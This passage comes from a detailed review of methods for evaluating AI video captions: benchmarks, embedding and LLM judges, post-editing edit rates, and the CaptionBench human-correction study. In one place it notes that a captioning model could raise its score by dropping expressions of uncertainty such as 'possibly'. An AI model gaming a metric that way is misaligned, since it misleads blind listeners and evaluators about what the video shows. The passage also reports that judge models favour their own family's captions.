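The test uses 786 videos of up to five minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1% for precision and 43.8% for recall on its descriptions of people and objects, so it left out more than it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more balanced, at 57.1% and 51.5%. Both did badly at keeping track of the same person or object from shot to shot (34.4% and 37.8%), a serious weakness for audio description, where the listener has to know who is acting. Three judge models gave the same output scores between 56.8% and 58.2%, while a method that rates the whole caption at once gave scores from 71.2% to 93.9%.

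A reference can be incomplete even when it is a structured record. One reference entry describes a person with a leaf blower who wears a plaid shirt, jeans and brown boots. Gemini 3.1 Pro added gray work gloves with orange accents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added black ones with orange accents. Each model's entry scored 3 for precision, while some other entries scored 5. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same orange accents, so the gloves are probably in the video and missing from the reference.

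The format also limits what the scores mean. The researchers left specialized captioning models out of the main comparison because those models could not follow the format. A good score shows that a model can fill in a record, but its prose descriptions could be better or worse than that record.

### Whether every mention is a claim

A caption can mention something without claiming that it is there. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't mean that anyone is present. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) collected 25,497 mentions of objects in captions that five models wrote for photographs. They identified four kinds of mention that don't claim an object is present: objects named to explain what something is for, objects shown in a picture or on a sign, objects the caption says are absent, and objects it offers only as a possibility ("possibly a remote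 control").

CHAIR, a widely used metric that checks each named object against a list of what the image contains, counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations. THRONE, which uses language models to check whether the caption implies that the object exists, also counted about half.

The mistake matters more as models improve. In captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.0% of object mentions made no claim, and CHAIR counted 49% of these as hallucinations. That is about 2.5 false alarms per hundred mentions, compared with roughly six real hallucinations. In captions by the older LLaVA-1.5, only 1.3% of mentions made no claim, and 28.2% of the rest were hallucinations.

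The study covers photographs, but the same problem can happen with events. If a caption says that a man reaches for his coat "as if to leave", a careless split produces the event "the man leaves", and the judge marks it false. A tester can reduce the problem by telling the judge to keep words such as "possibly" and "as if" when it splits the text. Otherwise a model could score higher by not expressing uncertainty, which would make its captions less useful to someone who can't see the video.

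### Central and trivial facts

Most of these tests give every unit the same weight. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OACap*, instead divide the facts in their benchmark, FSCap-Bench, into core facts, which carry the main content of the video, and support facts, which add detail. Annotators checked the facts against the 498 videos, and each core fact also has a weight. The score is

0.8 × 2PR_core/(P + R_core) + 0.2 × R_support,

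where P is the precision of the caption's claims and the two R values are the recall for core and support facts.

Suppose that three of the ten reference events in the worked count above are core, with equal weights, and seven are support. A description that covers all three core events and two support events scores 0.74, while one that covers one core event and four support events scores 0.48, although both have a plain F1 of 0.60. The researchers chose the 0.8, and the list of core facts, like any list of omissions, depends on the description's purpose.

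To test the score, Shi and colleagues edited 300 accurate captions, which averaged 0.929 before editing. Adding about 20% more correct detail raised the average to 0.969, while adding about 20% false content lowered it to 0.875. Deleting core facts lowered it to 0.884, and deleting support facts lowered it to 0.904. For each type of edit, the score moved in the right direction on at least 93% of captions. A version of ARGUS with a Qwen judge moved slightly in the wrong direction for both kinds of addition. The researchers note that the test doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores, or whether splitting the captions another way would give the same result.

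OACap is a captioning system that drafts a caption, looks for gaps and doubtful claims, and goes back to the video to check them, for example by enlarging part of a frame or sampling more frames. On FSCap-Bench, it improved the scores of two Qwen models by 1.9 and 5.2 points, and that of a third, Qwen3.8-27B, by almost 21 (from 66.5 to 87.2). On VCapsBench, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy by only one point. The gain may be larger on FSCap-Bench partly because Shi and colleagues chose videos with at least two details that need a closer look. Automatic tools also proposed candidate facts for the annotators, which could favor a captioner that uses similar tools.

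### Turning a caption back into a video

Shi and colleagues also tried a test that needs no reference. A model captions a video, a video generator makes a new video from the caption, and the same model captions the new video. Another model splits both captions into facts, and a third matches them. If the two captions contain A and B facts and M facts match, the score is 2M/(A + B). The idea is that when the first caption has more usable visual information, more of its facts should reappear in the second caption.

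The evaluation used 33 videos, two Qwen captioners and two video generators. The best combination scored 0.291, and 71% to 83% of the facts in the original caption were lost. Much of that loss may come from the generator, because lengthening its videos from 10 to 60 seconds raised one captioner's score from 0.231 to 0.291.

The test can't detect hallucinations because it measures how much of a caption is preserved under fixed conditions, not whether the caption was true of the original video. If the first caption invents a dog, the generator may draw one, the second caption may then mention it, and the test would count the dog as a success.

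### Scores for current models

None of these benchmark papers gives a score for Gemini 4, GPT-6 or a current Claude model. The only Claude scores are in *Vript*, for versions 3 and 3.5. All the published FSCap-Bench scores are for Qwen models. The table shows one of the newest commercial models in each of the other papers.

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K | GPT-4o | 43.4% | 35.7% |
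| CAPability, events | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.0% | 39.7% |
| NOAH, original events | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 84.7% |
| AVSCapBench, all events | Gemini 3 Pro | Not measured | 61.0% |
| OmniCapBench, actions within shots | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 53.3% |

The NOAH figures are 100% minus its event-level error rates, and the OmniCapBench figures are average grades for matched entries. The tests count different things, so the rows don't show progress over time. GPT-4o's precision, for example, is 43.4% on DREAM-1K, 86.4% on NOAH and 92.1% on CAPability's events.

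Testing a newer model is affordable for anyone who has the videos and references. Lee and colleagues paid about $240 to judge 9,000 NOAH captions for both inventions and omissions with GPT-4o, and about $20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

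## Whether automatic judges can be trusted

Most of the scores in the last three sections depend on a judge model's verdicts. A captioner looks better than it is if the judge misses errors, and worse if the judge reports errors that aren't there. Automatic judges work in several ways, each with its own blind spots.

### Shared words

BLEU-4 and CIDEr compare a caption with human references and don't use the video. BLEU-4 counts how many of the caption's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a reference. CIDEr does something similar but gives more weight to rare sequences, so "badminton" counts for more than "in a".

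Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *EMScore*, show how word overlap can misrank captions, using a video of children playing badminton in a gym. One caption describes several boys with rackets playing badminton indoors, and human raters gave it 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another says the children are "playing ball and different games", and the raters gave it 0.50. ROUGE-L, another word-overlap score, gave the better caption 0.21 and the worse one 0.52, because the worse one shares more wording with the references. Changing "opens the door" to "closes the door" also barely affects a word-overlap score, since every other word still matches.

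### Similarity between text and frames

Embedding scores compare the caption with the video itself. They use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. If an image and a text match, their embeddings should point in similar directions.

EMScore makes this comparison at two levels. It averages the embeddings of all the frames and compares the result with the embedding of the whole caption. It also compares every word with every frame. If s(w, f) is the similarity between word w and frame f, then

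P = the average over all words of the highest s(w, f) in any frame

R = the average over all frames of the highest s(w, f) for any word.

EMScore combines P and R into an F1 score, with extra weight on rare words, and then averages the two levels.

EMScore ignores the order of a video's frames. Given the captions "she waves, then locks the door" and "she locks the door, then waves", it matches "waves" best to a frame with a raised hand and "locks" to a frame with a key, wherever those frames occur. The captions get slightly different scores because CLIP's text encoder takes account of word order, but the difference doesn't depend on which action came first on screen. Shuffling the frames would leave every average and maximum unchanged, so a caption gets the same score for a video and for the same frames in reverse. EMScore therefore prefers the same caption for both videos and is wrong about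 one of them.

In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) built a similar score called PAC-S. They retrained the last step of CLIP on carefully captioned photographs, plus computer-generated images and captions as extra examples of good matches. This raised the rank correlation with expert ratings of photo captions from 0.512 for plain CLIP to 0.543. For video, PAC-S averages and matches frames as EMScore does, so it can't detect the order of events either.

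Embedding scores are better at detecting when a description names the wrong object. Shi and colleagues tested EMScore on 1,900 pairs of paragraphs that differed in at least one noun, such as "cat" for "dog". It gave the correct paragraph the higher score in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 66.1% for BLEU-4. EMScore agreed much less well with human ratings of ordinary captions. Across 18,000 captions, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.23, while the raters' correlation with each other was 0.57.

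### Models that check the text against the video

Owl-Con is a small video model, mPLUG-Owl-Video, fine-tuned on VideoCon, a dataset of contrasting captions. It estimates whether a video supports a text, but it gives one score for the whole text, so the user can't tell which claim was wrong.

*FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split a description into small facts and turn each into a yes/no question, which a video model answers. Checking only small facts can miss errors. If a video shows one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, a description that puts both on the same person may pass the separate checks for "red clothes" and "blue hat". *FIFA* therefore also checks larger facts that combine everything the description says about the people and objects in an event.

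The language model also records which questions depend on others. A fact scores 1 if the answer to its question is yes and every fact it depends on also scores 1, and 0 otherwise. If there is no dog, "the dog is white" scores 0 even when the video model's answer is yes. The description's score is the average of its facts' scores.

Human checks of FIFA found that its weak point is the video model that answers the questions. For video descriptions, the extracted questions had a precision and recall of about 95%, and 99% of the recorded dependencies were valid. But the best of six video models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered only 80% of the questions correctly. On 60 descriptions, FIFA's scores correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for BLEU-4. Like any method that takes its questions from the description, FIFA can't detect omissions.

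The simplest approach is to show a general model such as Gemini the video and the text, and ask whether the text is right. This judge has the same weaknesses as other video models. It works from sampled frames and may misread them in the same way as the model that wrote the caption.

### One altered detail at a time

Chen and colleagues compared fifteen methods on VidHalLoc, whose 2,000 pairs each consist of a true statement and a copy with one detail changed. The results cover 800 of the pairs, 100 for each of the eight error types. Each method judged the two statements separately, and a pair counted as correct only if the method accepted the true one and rejected the false one.

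| Method | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.00% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.50% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.63% |
| Owl-Con | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.13% |
| PAC-S | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.25% |
| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 72.4% | 25.6% | 2.13% |

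The best general models easily beat the four specialized tools, although LLaVA-NeXT-Video did worse than all four. Part of the gap may be because the tools use older models. Those behind PAC-S, EMScore and Owl-Con are also smaller, though FIFA's video model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is larger than Qwen3.6-27B. The best general models date from 2025 or early 2026, so current ones may do better still.

FIFA rejected more than half of the true statements. Chen and colleagues required a FIFA score of at least 0.8, so a statement with fewer than five facts passes only if the video model answers yes for every fact. If the model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a true statement with three facts has a 51% chance of passing (0.8³), and one with four facts has a 41% chance. FIFA actually passed 44% of the true statements. Splitting a text into more facts gives the judge more chances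 to make a mistake about a correct text.

### How a judge can do worse than a coin

As with VideoHallucer's paired questions, flipping a coin for each statement would get 25% of pairs right. PAC-S got only 7.25% because it usually gave both statements the same verdict, accepting both in 40.5% of pairs and rejecting both in 49.6%.

This happens because PAC-S applied the same threshold to every video, accepting any statement that scored above about 0.756. Its scores depend far more on the video and the general subject than on a single detail. Suppose the true statement about one video scores 0.800 and the false one 0.795, while for another video the scores are 0.700 and 0.695. PAC-S ranks both pairs correctly, but it accepts both statements about the first video and rejects both about the second. It gets a pair right only when the threshold falls between the two scores.

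Without a threshold, a metric only has to score the correct statement in each pair above the incorrect one. PAC-S does this for 60.4% of pairs, EMScore for 61.8%, Owl-Con for 70.3% and FIFA for 74.9%, where chance is 50% and a tie counts as half. So an embedding score is slightly useful for choosing between two captions of the same clip, but almost useless for deciding whether a caption is correct. EMScore's 61.8% is far below the 89.5% it reached on its developers' own test, where the altered detail was always a noun.

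### Actions, order and camera movement

All four specialized tools did worse on changes over time than on objects and their properties. The table shows the share of pairs each tool got right.

| Method | Objects, properties and positions | Actions | Order of events | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA | 42.4% | 31% | 21% | 13% |
| Owl-Con | 42.4% | 21% | 12% | 20% |
| PAC-S | 10.0% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
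| EMScore | 8.0% | 8% | 1% | 3% |

EMScore gave the true statement the higher score in 41% of the pairs testing the order of events, and PAC-S did so in 45%. With 100 pairs, both results are compatible with the 50% expected from a score that ignores frame order. Owl-Con ranked 73.5% of these pairs correctly, so it is somewhat sensitive to order, but the difference between its scores was seldom large enough to cross its threshold.

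The general models have the same weakness. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 67% on actions, order and camera movement and about 94% on the other types, a gap of 26.6 points. GPT-5 scored about 66% and 87%. Harder videos don't explain the gap, because it was almost the same as in the full test when both kinds of pair came from the same videos. Across 198 videos that each supplied one pair of each kind, the gap averaged 19.1 points for all fifteen methods.

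In one pair of statements, the true one says people are riding horses through shallow water, and the false one says they are leading the horses. Gemini 3 Flash accepted both. In another pair, the true statement says the camera pans right from a goat pen toward a boy, and the false one says it zooms in. None of the fifteen methods judged both statements correctly, and GPT-5 accepted the false one and rejected the true one. Judges like these will score a captioner that confuses actions higher than one that makes the same number of mistakes about colors.

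### Whole captions with natural errors

VidHalLoc's errors are artificial. Khedia and colleagues used real captions to test whether automatic scores could separate the clip summaries that human reviewers had accepted from those they had rejected.

They report the result as an AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted caption gets a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. If two accepted captions score 0.5 and 0.3, and two rejected ones score 0.4 and 0.2, the accepted caption scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A scoring method that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. Unlike VidHalLoc's main measure, the AUC needs no threshold.

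| Score | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.510 | 0.473 to 0.546 |
| CIDEr-style score | 0.528 | 0.488 to 0.567 |
| Length of the summary (shorter is better) | 0.524 | 0.486 to 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, number of defects found | 0.558 | 0.519 to 0.597 |

BLEU-4 and the CIDEr-style score, which compared each summary with approved summaries of the same clip, did no better than counting words. The approved summaries had begun as other models' drafts. Using only the reviewers' corrections as references didn't help, and gave BLEU-4 an AUC of 0.479.

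BLEU-4 also ranked the models misleadingly. Qwen3.8-27B came third of six on average BLEU-4, although reviewers accepted fewer of its summaries than any other model's. This was partly because the references included summaries from Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the same family. When the references came from three other developers' models, Qwen3.8-27B dropped to fourth, still ahead of Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

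Only the Gemini judge had an interval that excluded 0.5, but its advantage was small. It found fewer defects in the accepted caption about 56% of the time.

### What was wrong with the Gemini judge

Khedia and colleagues originally ran the judge to check whether reviewers had missed anything. It processed each video and listed the important defects in the model's whole output, both the summary and the timeline, but the human verdict in the AUC test covered only the summary. This mismatch probably lowered the AUC, because 35% of the accepted summaries came with at least one timeline entry that the same annotator had rejected. If the judge correctly listed those timeline errors, it would seem to be finding faults in an accepted summary.

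Disagreement between judges is harder to excuse. When Kimi K3 repeated the check on 130 captions, the two judges often disagreed about whether a reviewer had missed a defect. Their kappa was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each judge also found the fewest defects in captions from its own family. Kimi K3 found an average of 0.48 defects per Kimi caption and 0.74 per caption from the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found an average of 1.19 in its own captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of the other models, although reviewers had ranked Gemini's summaries second to last. Bias toward its own captions is one explanation, but Gemini also wrote the shortest captions, so they had fewer statements that any judge could mark as defects.

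Khedia and colleagues decided not to use either judge's output in their verdicts. For the human verdicts, one annotator judged each caption and a second person checked the work, so nobody measured how often two independent reviewers would agree. Random disagreement between reviewers would pull the AUC of even a very good automatic judge towards 0.5.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

Gemini 3 Flash got 84% of the VidHalLoc pairs right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on different videos, could barely separate good captions from bad ones. There are several reasons to expect a similar gap even with a single model.

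A judge that rarely rejects a true claim can still often reject a correct caption, because a caption contains many claims. On VidHalLoc, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 98.25% of true claims and GPT-5 accepted 83.63%. At those rates, Gemini 3 Flash would accept every claim in a correct 20-claim caption about 70% of the time, and GPT-5 about 3% of the time. These figures are rough because they assume that verdicts on the same caption are independent, and real verdicts are not.

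With a real caption, the judge also has to find the error first, whereas VidHalLoc's statements are short and its questions often specify where to look. For example, the question about the goat pen covers only what the camera does between 20 and 24 seconds.

Nakada and colleagues tested the harder task, locating the errors, on one-sentence captions written by older models. People had marked the exact words that were wrong. The best untuned video model found 15.2% of the marked passages exactly. After training on captions with planted errors, VideoLLaMA3 found 30.1% exactly and 45.6% at least in part. Training on natural errors worked better than training on planted ones. Training on 500 captions with human-marked errors gave a score of 55.6% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 42.5% for 500 captions with planted errors. It took about 5,000 captions with planted errors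 to match the 500 human-marked ones. These were 7-billion-parameter models, well behind current ones.

Natural errors may also be harder for a judge to catch because a video model has already made them. VidHalLoc's false statements come from a language model that changed a true fact without seeing the video. A captioner's error often comes from the frames, as when two hands on a cloth suggest wringing, and a judge that sees similar frames may make the same mistake. Reviewers also reject captions for leaving out important events, which VidHalLoc doesn't test.

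### How to validate a judge

A judge needs testing on the kind of caption it will score. People should watch the video and label a sample of the caption's claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label part of the sample independently to show how much agreement is possible. If the judge needs a threshold, the tester should set it on captions that aren't used in the test. PAC-S got 13% right on the 100 pairs that Chen and colleagues used to choose its threshold, but 7.25% on the rest.

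The labels give two error rates, and overall accuracy hides the difference between them. Let c be the share of false claims that the judge catches, a the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, and t the real share of false claims. The judge will then flag

m = t × c + (1 − t) × a

of all claims. Suppose 5% of a captioner's claims are false. With the rates from VidHalLoc, Gemini 3 Flash would flag 5.9% of the claims and GPT-5 would flag 20.2%, although GPT-5 catches more of the false ones. When most claims are true, false alarms dominate the result. In the human check of ARGUS, too, most of the disputed verdicts were false alarms.

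If the two rates are known, a tester can work backwards:

t = (m − a)/(c − a).

For GPT-5, (0.202 − 0.164)/(0.928 − 0.164) recovers the 5%. The rates should be measured separately for each captioner, because a judge may raise more false alarms about a model that mentions more background detail. They should also be measured for each type of error, since a judge with a good average can still miss half the mistakes about actions.

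Estimating c takes the most work, because false claims are rare. With 100 false claims, an estimate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and if 5% of claims are false, finding 100 means checking about 2,000. It takes less work to check every claim the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weight the sample to represent all the unflagged claims. Claims from the same clip tend to be right or wrong together, so the sample should cover many clips.

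It also helps to compare the judge with a method that doesn't use the visual input. Caption length did about as well as the CIDEr-style score in the AUC test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found something similar with tools that use the captioner's internal signals to detect invented objects in photo captions. The best tool had an average AUC of 0.813, while the object's position in the caption alone gave 0.797. For video, a tester can run the judge with no frames, or shuffle them as in INFACT to see whether the judge uses their order.

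A judge shouldn't score captions from its own model family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's captions. A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers adjusted for how high each judge's scores were overall and for how well each model's captions scored across all the judges. All 12 models still favored their own captions. Some also favored related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did with other LLaVA models, possibly because they share components and training data. Combining several judges' scores with fitted weights reduced the bias.

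That study used one-sentence captions of photographs, and the bias may not be the same for video. In NOAH, the GPT-4o and Gemini judges each found invented details in fewer captions from the other's model family than from their own. The safest choice for comparing Gemini, GPT and Qwen captions is a judge from a fourth family. If the tester instead uses several judges and drops each one's verdicts on its own family, different judges will have scored different models, so the scores also need adjusting for how strict each judge is.

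## What people find when they correct captions

A person can watch the video and correct the caption instead of scoring it, so that the edits record what was wrong. This method, called post-editing, comes from machine translation, where researchers in the 1990s measured errors by counting an editor's keystrokes.

### Counting the edits

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced what became the usual score, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). An editor changes the machine's translation until it is fluent and has the right meaning, with as few edits as possible. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase. The score is

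HTER = number of edits / number of words in the reference.

An editor correcting a caption works from the video instead of a source text. Suppose a model writes "a woman squeezes the cloth" and the editor changes it to "a woman cleans the wall with the cloth". That takes one replacement and three insertions. The corrected caption is the reference and has eight words, so HTER is 4/8, or 50%.

Comparing a draft with a corrected version of itself avoids penalizing it for harmless differences in wording. Snover and colleagues tested two translation systems on 100 Arabic sentences. The average edit rate was 49.6% when they compared the output with four existing human translations and 33.5% when they compared it with the corrected versions, so about a third of the apparent error was acceptable variation.

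An edit count is still a rough measure of quality, because changing "opens" to "closes" counts for no more than fixing a typo. In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) compared HTER with people's direct ratings of translations in nine language pairs and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.78.

The count also depends on the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), experts in language technology had an edit rate more than 10 points higher than translators did. Some texts went to only one of the two groups, so differences between the editors may not explain the whole gap. But if strict editors corrected one model's captions and lenient editors corrected another's, the edit rates could differ by that much even if the models were equally good.

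### What an edit records, and what it costs

Correcting the marble-floor caption pairs the false claim with the true one and produces a usable caption, whereas a rating of two out of five would show only that something was badly wrong. If editors also label the errors they correct, developers can count how often each kind occurs.

An edit alone doesn't show why it was made, however. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had people write a critique of the draft caption, which a model then used to revise it. In one record, the draft described a diver's legs as bent, and the person critiquing it wrote that the legs stay straight throughout the dive.

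They report that correcting the captions for one clip of about six seconds took 15 minutes and produced about 405 words. For every ten clips, the annotator earned $30 in base pay and the reviewer $15, a total of $4.50 per clip before bonuses and deductions. The largest cost was training, because a new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid practice. These captions cover camera work and spatial layout in far more detail than most uses require, so a simpler task should cost less.

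Captions can still contain errors after people correct them. Cen and colleagues had their best annotators check a sample from PE-Video, a dataset in which people had already corrected a model's drafts. The annotators found left hands described as right hands, and a piece of green paper on a screen described as a device with a green screen. Snover and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in machine translation. When other people checked the edited sentences without seeing the machine's draft, they changed 0.63 words per sentence on average, and the edit rate rose because the first editors had favored the draft.

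### How CaptionBench works

The most detailed post-editing study of video captions is CaptionBench, by Khedia and colleagues at Deccan AI. According to the company's funding announcement, *$25M in Series A* (2026), it started with data annotation and has a network of over a million contributors. Its business would benefit from evidence that automatic scores are unreliable and human corrections are informative, which is what the study reports. In the study's favor, Khedia and colleagues fixed the error types in advance and reported several hypotheses that failed. They offer the captions and corrections on request, but they cannot redistribute 89 of the 196 clips, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

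Each of the six models wrote a summary and a timeline for every clip. The summaries had a median length of 64 to 95 words, depending on the model. The timelines had a median length of 224 words. They divided the clip into about four windows and described the camera work and the action separately in each.

Twenty-one annotators watched the clips in August 2026. They either accepted each summary or corrected it and labeled the errors, using the six types described earlier. They then did the same for every window. Another person checked the result and could change it. This produced verdicts on 1,144 summaries, 392 of them rejections, and on 4,672 windows.

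The clips came from a stock footage site (107), first-person recordings of household activities (35) and internal uploads of unrecorded origin (54). Twelve were deliberately altered, most of them by playing the footage backwards. Excluding these twelve barely changed the results. All but 15 clips were shorter than 30 seconds, and every model received the same prompt, so the results may not hold for long videos or for prompts that ask for a different kind of description.

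### How often people accepted the captions

The table covers the 172 clips that have a final verdict for all six models. A near-total rewrite is a correction that replaced most of the text in at least one window.

| Model | Summaries accepted | Windows accepted | Captions with a near-total rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 80.7% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 68.4% | 16.3% |
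| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 73.7% | 9.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 71.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 64.3% | 14.0% |

When models were compared on accepted summaries, only 4 of the 15 gaps between them remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Those four gaps are between Qwen3.8-27B and each of the top four models, which are too close to one another to rank. Adjusting for differences between annotators and between clips makes a fifth gap significant, between Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

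Most rejected captions had more than a trivial slip, but 34.7% of them were corrected by changing fewer than six words. If only corrections of at least six words count, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B have almost the same rejection rate across all their captions (27.7% and 27.6%). Gemini's captions needed large corrections more often, with at least 16 words changed in 16.0% of them, against 12.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. Many of the corrections to Qwen3.8-27B's captions were small.

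Only 2 of the 172 clips were hard for all six models, and 25 were hard for none of them. A set of "hard" clips built from one model's failures will therefore mostly contain clips that are hard for that model in particular, and it will make other models look better than they are.

### Similar accuracy, different faults

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B are too close to rank by accepted summaries, but their errors differ. The table shows the share of each model's captions that have at least one error of each type in the timeline.

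| Model | Factual error | Omission | Segmentation | Camera or shot | Unsupported inference | Order or timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 24.9% | 16.6% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 36.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 13.9% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.5% | 13.9% | 10.8% | 11.3% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 32.1% | 19.5% | 17.9% | 13.7% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 23.9% | 18.1% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
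| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.4% | 19.3% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Nearly half of Qwen3.8-27B's captions contained false statements, more than for any other model, but it was the best at dividing clips into events. Gemini's captions omitted the most, and it was the worst at dividing clips. The differences in false statements and segmentation are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference in omissions is under 5 points, which chance could easily produce with about 190 captions per model.

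The edits give better evidence that Gemini says too little. Annotators lengthened 65% of the passages they changed in its timelines, compared with 50% for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemini also wrote the shortest summaries and timelines of the six models. Anyone correcting captions should therefore watch for missing events in Gemini's and check each claim in Qwen3.8-27B's.

These rates are minimums, because annotators labeled errors only in text they rejected. If they noticed a small mistake but accepted the window anyway, the data don't include it.

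When segmenting videos, models started a new window where nothing had changed in 7.4% of captions, merged two separate events in 3.8%, and put the boundary in the wrong place in another 3.1%.

### Reading the whole caption or one window at a time

Annotators recorded every type of error more often in the timeline than in the summary, and the difference was largest for camera errors.

| Error type | In the summary | In the timeline | Ratio |
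|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Omission | 11.5% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| Camera or shot | 2.7% | 12.8% | 4.7 |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.8 |

Khedia and colleagues attribute this to close reading, since the annotators, footage and error types were the same. But the models wrote the summary and the timeline separately, so the annotators were checking different text. The timeline is usually two to three times as long, so it has more statements that could be wrong. It also has a field for camera work in every window, whereas a summary that never mentions the camera has no camera errors.

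The paper suggests that the effect of the camera field explains why camera errors rose more than the others. It attributes the general increase to closer reading, but the extra text could explain some or all of it. A cleaner test would have annotators judge the same paragraph twice, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence.

A good summary doesn't guarantee a good timeline. Overall, 35.1% of accepted summaries came with at least one rejected window, with rates ranging from 28.7% for Qwen3.8-27B to 42.5% for Muse Spark 1.2. Conversely, 12.5% of rejected summaries came with a timeline that had no rejected windows. A buyer who plans to use timestamps for search or editing should therefore test the timeline itself.

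### From two hands to two people

In the marble-floor caption, Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed one person's two hands to two people. It then described the two working together, which didn't happen, and left out the cleaning of the wall.

The annotator rejected the summary and all three windows, labeling each a factual error, and a reviewer agreed. Counting rejected passages would give four failures, though all four probably came from one mistake about whose hands were shown.

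The paper mentions no omission label for this caption, even though the caption leaves out the cleaning. If annotators often chose the factual label when a false action had replaced a true one, the study's omission rates understate how often captions leave out a central event.

### Frequent errors and costly ones

Annotators did not rate how serious each error was, so Khedia and colleagues estimated severity from the size of the correction. They compared the original and corrected text of each rejected window using

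similarity = 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts score 1. A score below 0.55 counts as a near-total rewrite.

| Error type | Captions affected | Repairs that were near-total rewrites | Near-total rewrites per 100 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 33.9% | 16.0% | 7.5 |
| Omission | 17.9% | 5.5% | 1.6 |
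| Camera or shot | 12.8% | 21.6% | 4.1 |
| Unsupported inference | 4.9% | 19.0% | 1.2 |
| Order or timing | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Factual errors caused the most rewriting overall. Camera errors affected fewer captions than omissions but led to more than twice as many near-total rewrites, probably because a model that mistakes camera movement for object movement describes actions that never happened. A developer who ranked errors only by frequency would fix omissions before camera errors, even if the aim was to reduce near-total rewrites.

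But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "A man opens a door" to "A man closes a door" reverses the event, yet the two captions have a similarity of 0.86, which puts the edit among the lightest corrections.

The formula also understates the severity of omissions. If the editor only adds text, the similarity falls below 0.55 only when the corrected text is more than 2.6 times as long as the original. An editor could add the most important event in the clip in a short sentence without coming close to that length.

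The ranking of the models depends on how the corrections are measured. Muse Spark 1.2 had the most captions with a near-total rewrite, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second fewest. But when ranked by the share of all text that changed, Gemini was the worst, at 10.6%, and Muse Spark 1.2 was the second best, at 2.9%. Corrections to Gemini's captions mostly added text, which rarely counts as severe under the similarity threshold, and the captions were short, so each addition was a larger share of the total. To find out which model makes the more serious mistakes, a tester would need people to rate the consequences of each error for the intended reader.

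### A false trade-off and other failed predictions

The near-zero correlation between omissions and factual errors mentioned earlier came from the timelines. In the summaries, the correlation was 0.71, so models that omitted more also tended to make more false statements. Neither result supports the idea that a model can avoid false statements by saying less.

Looking only at rejected windows in the same data can create a false trade-off between factual errors and omissions. Khedia and colleagues found a correlation of −0.52 between the two in rejected windows, but −0.01 across all windows.

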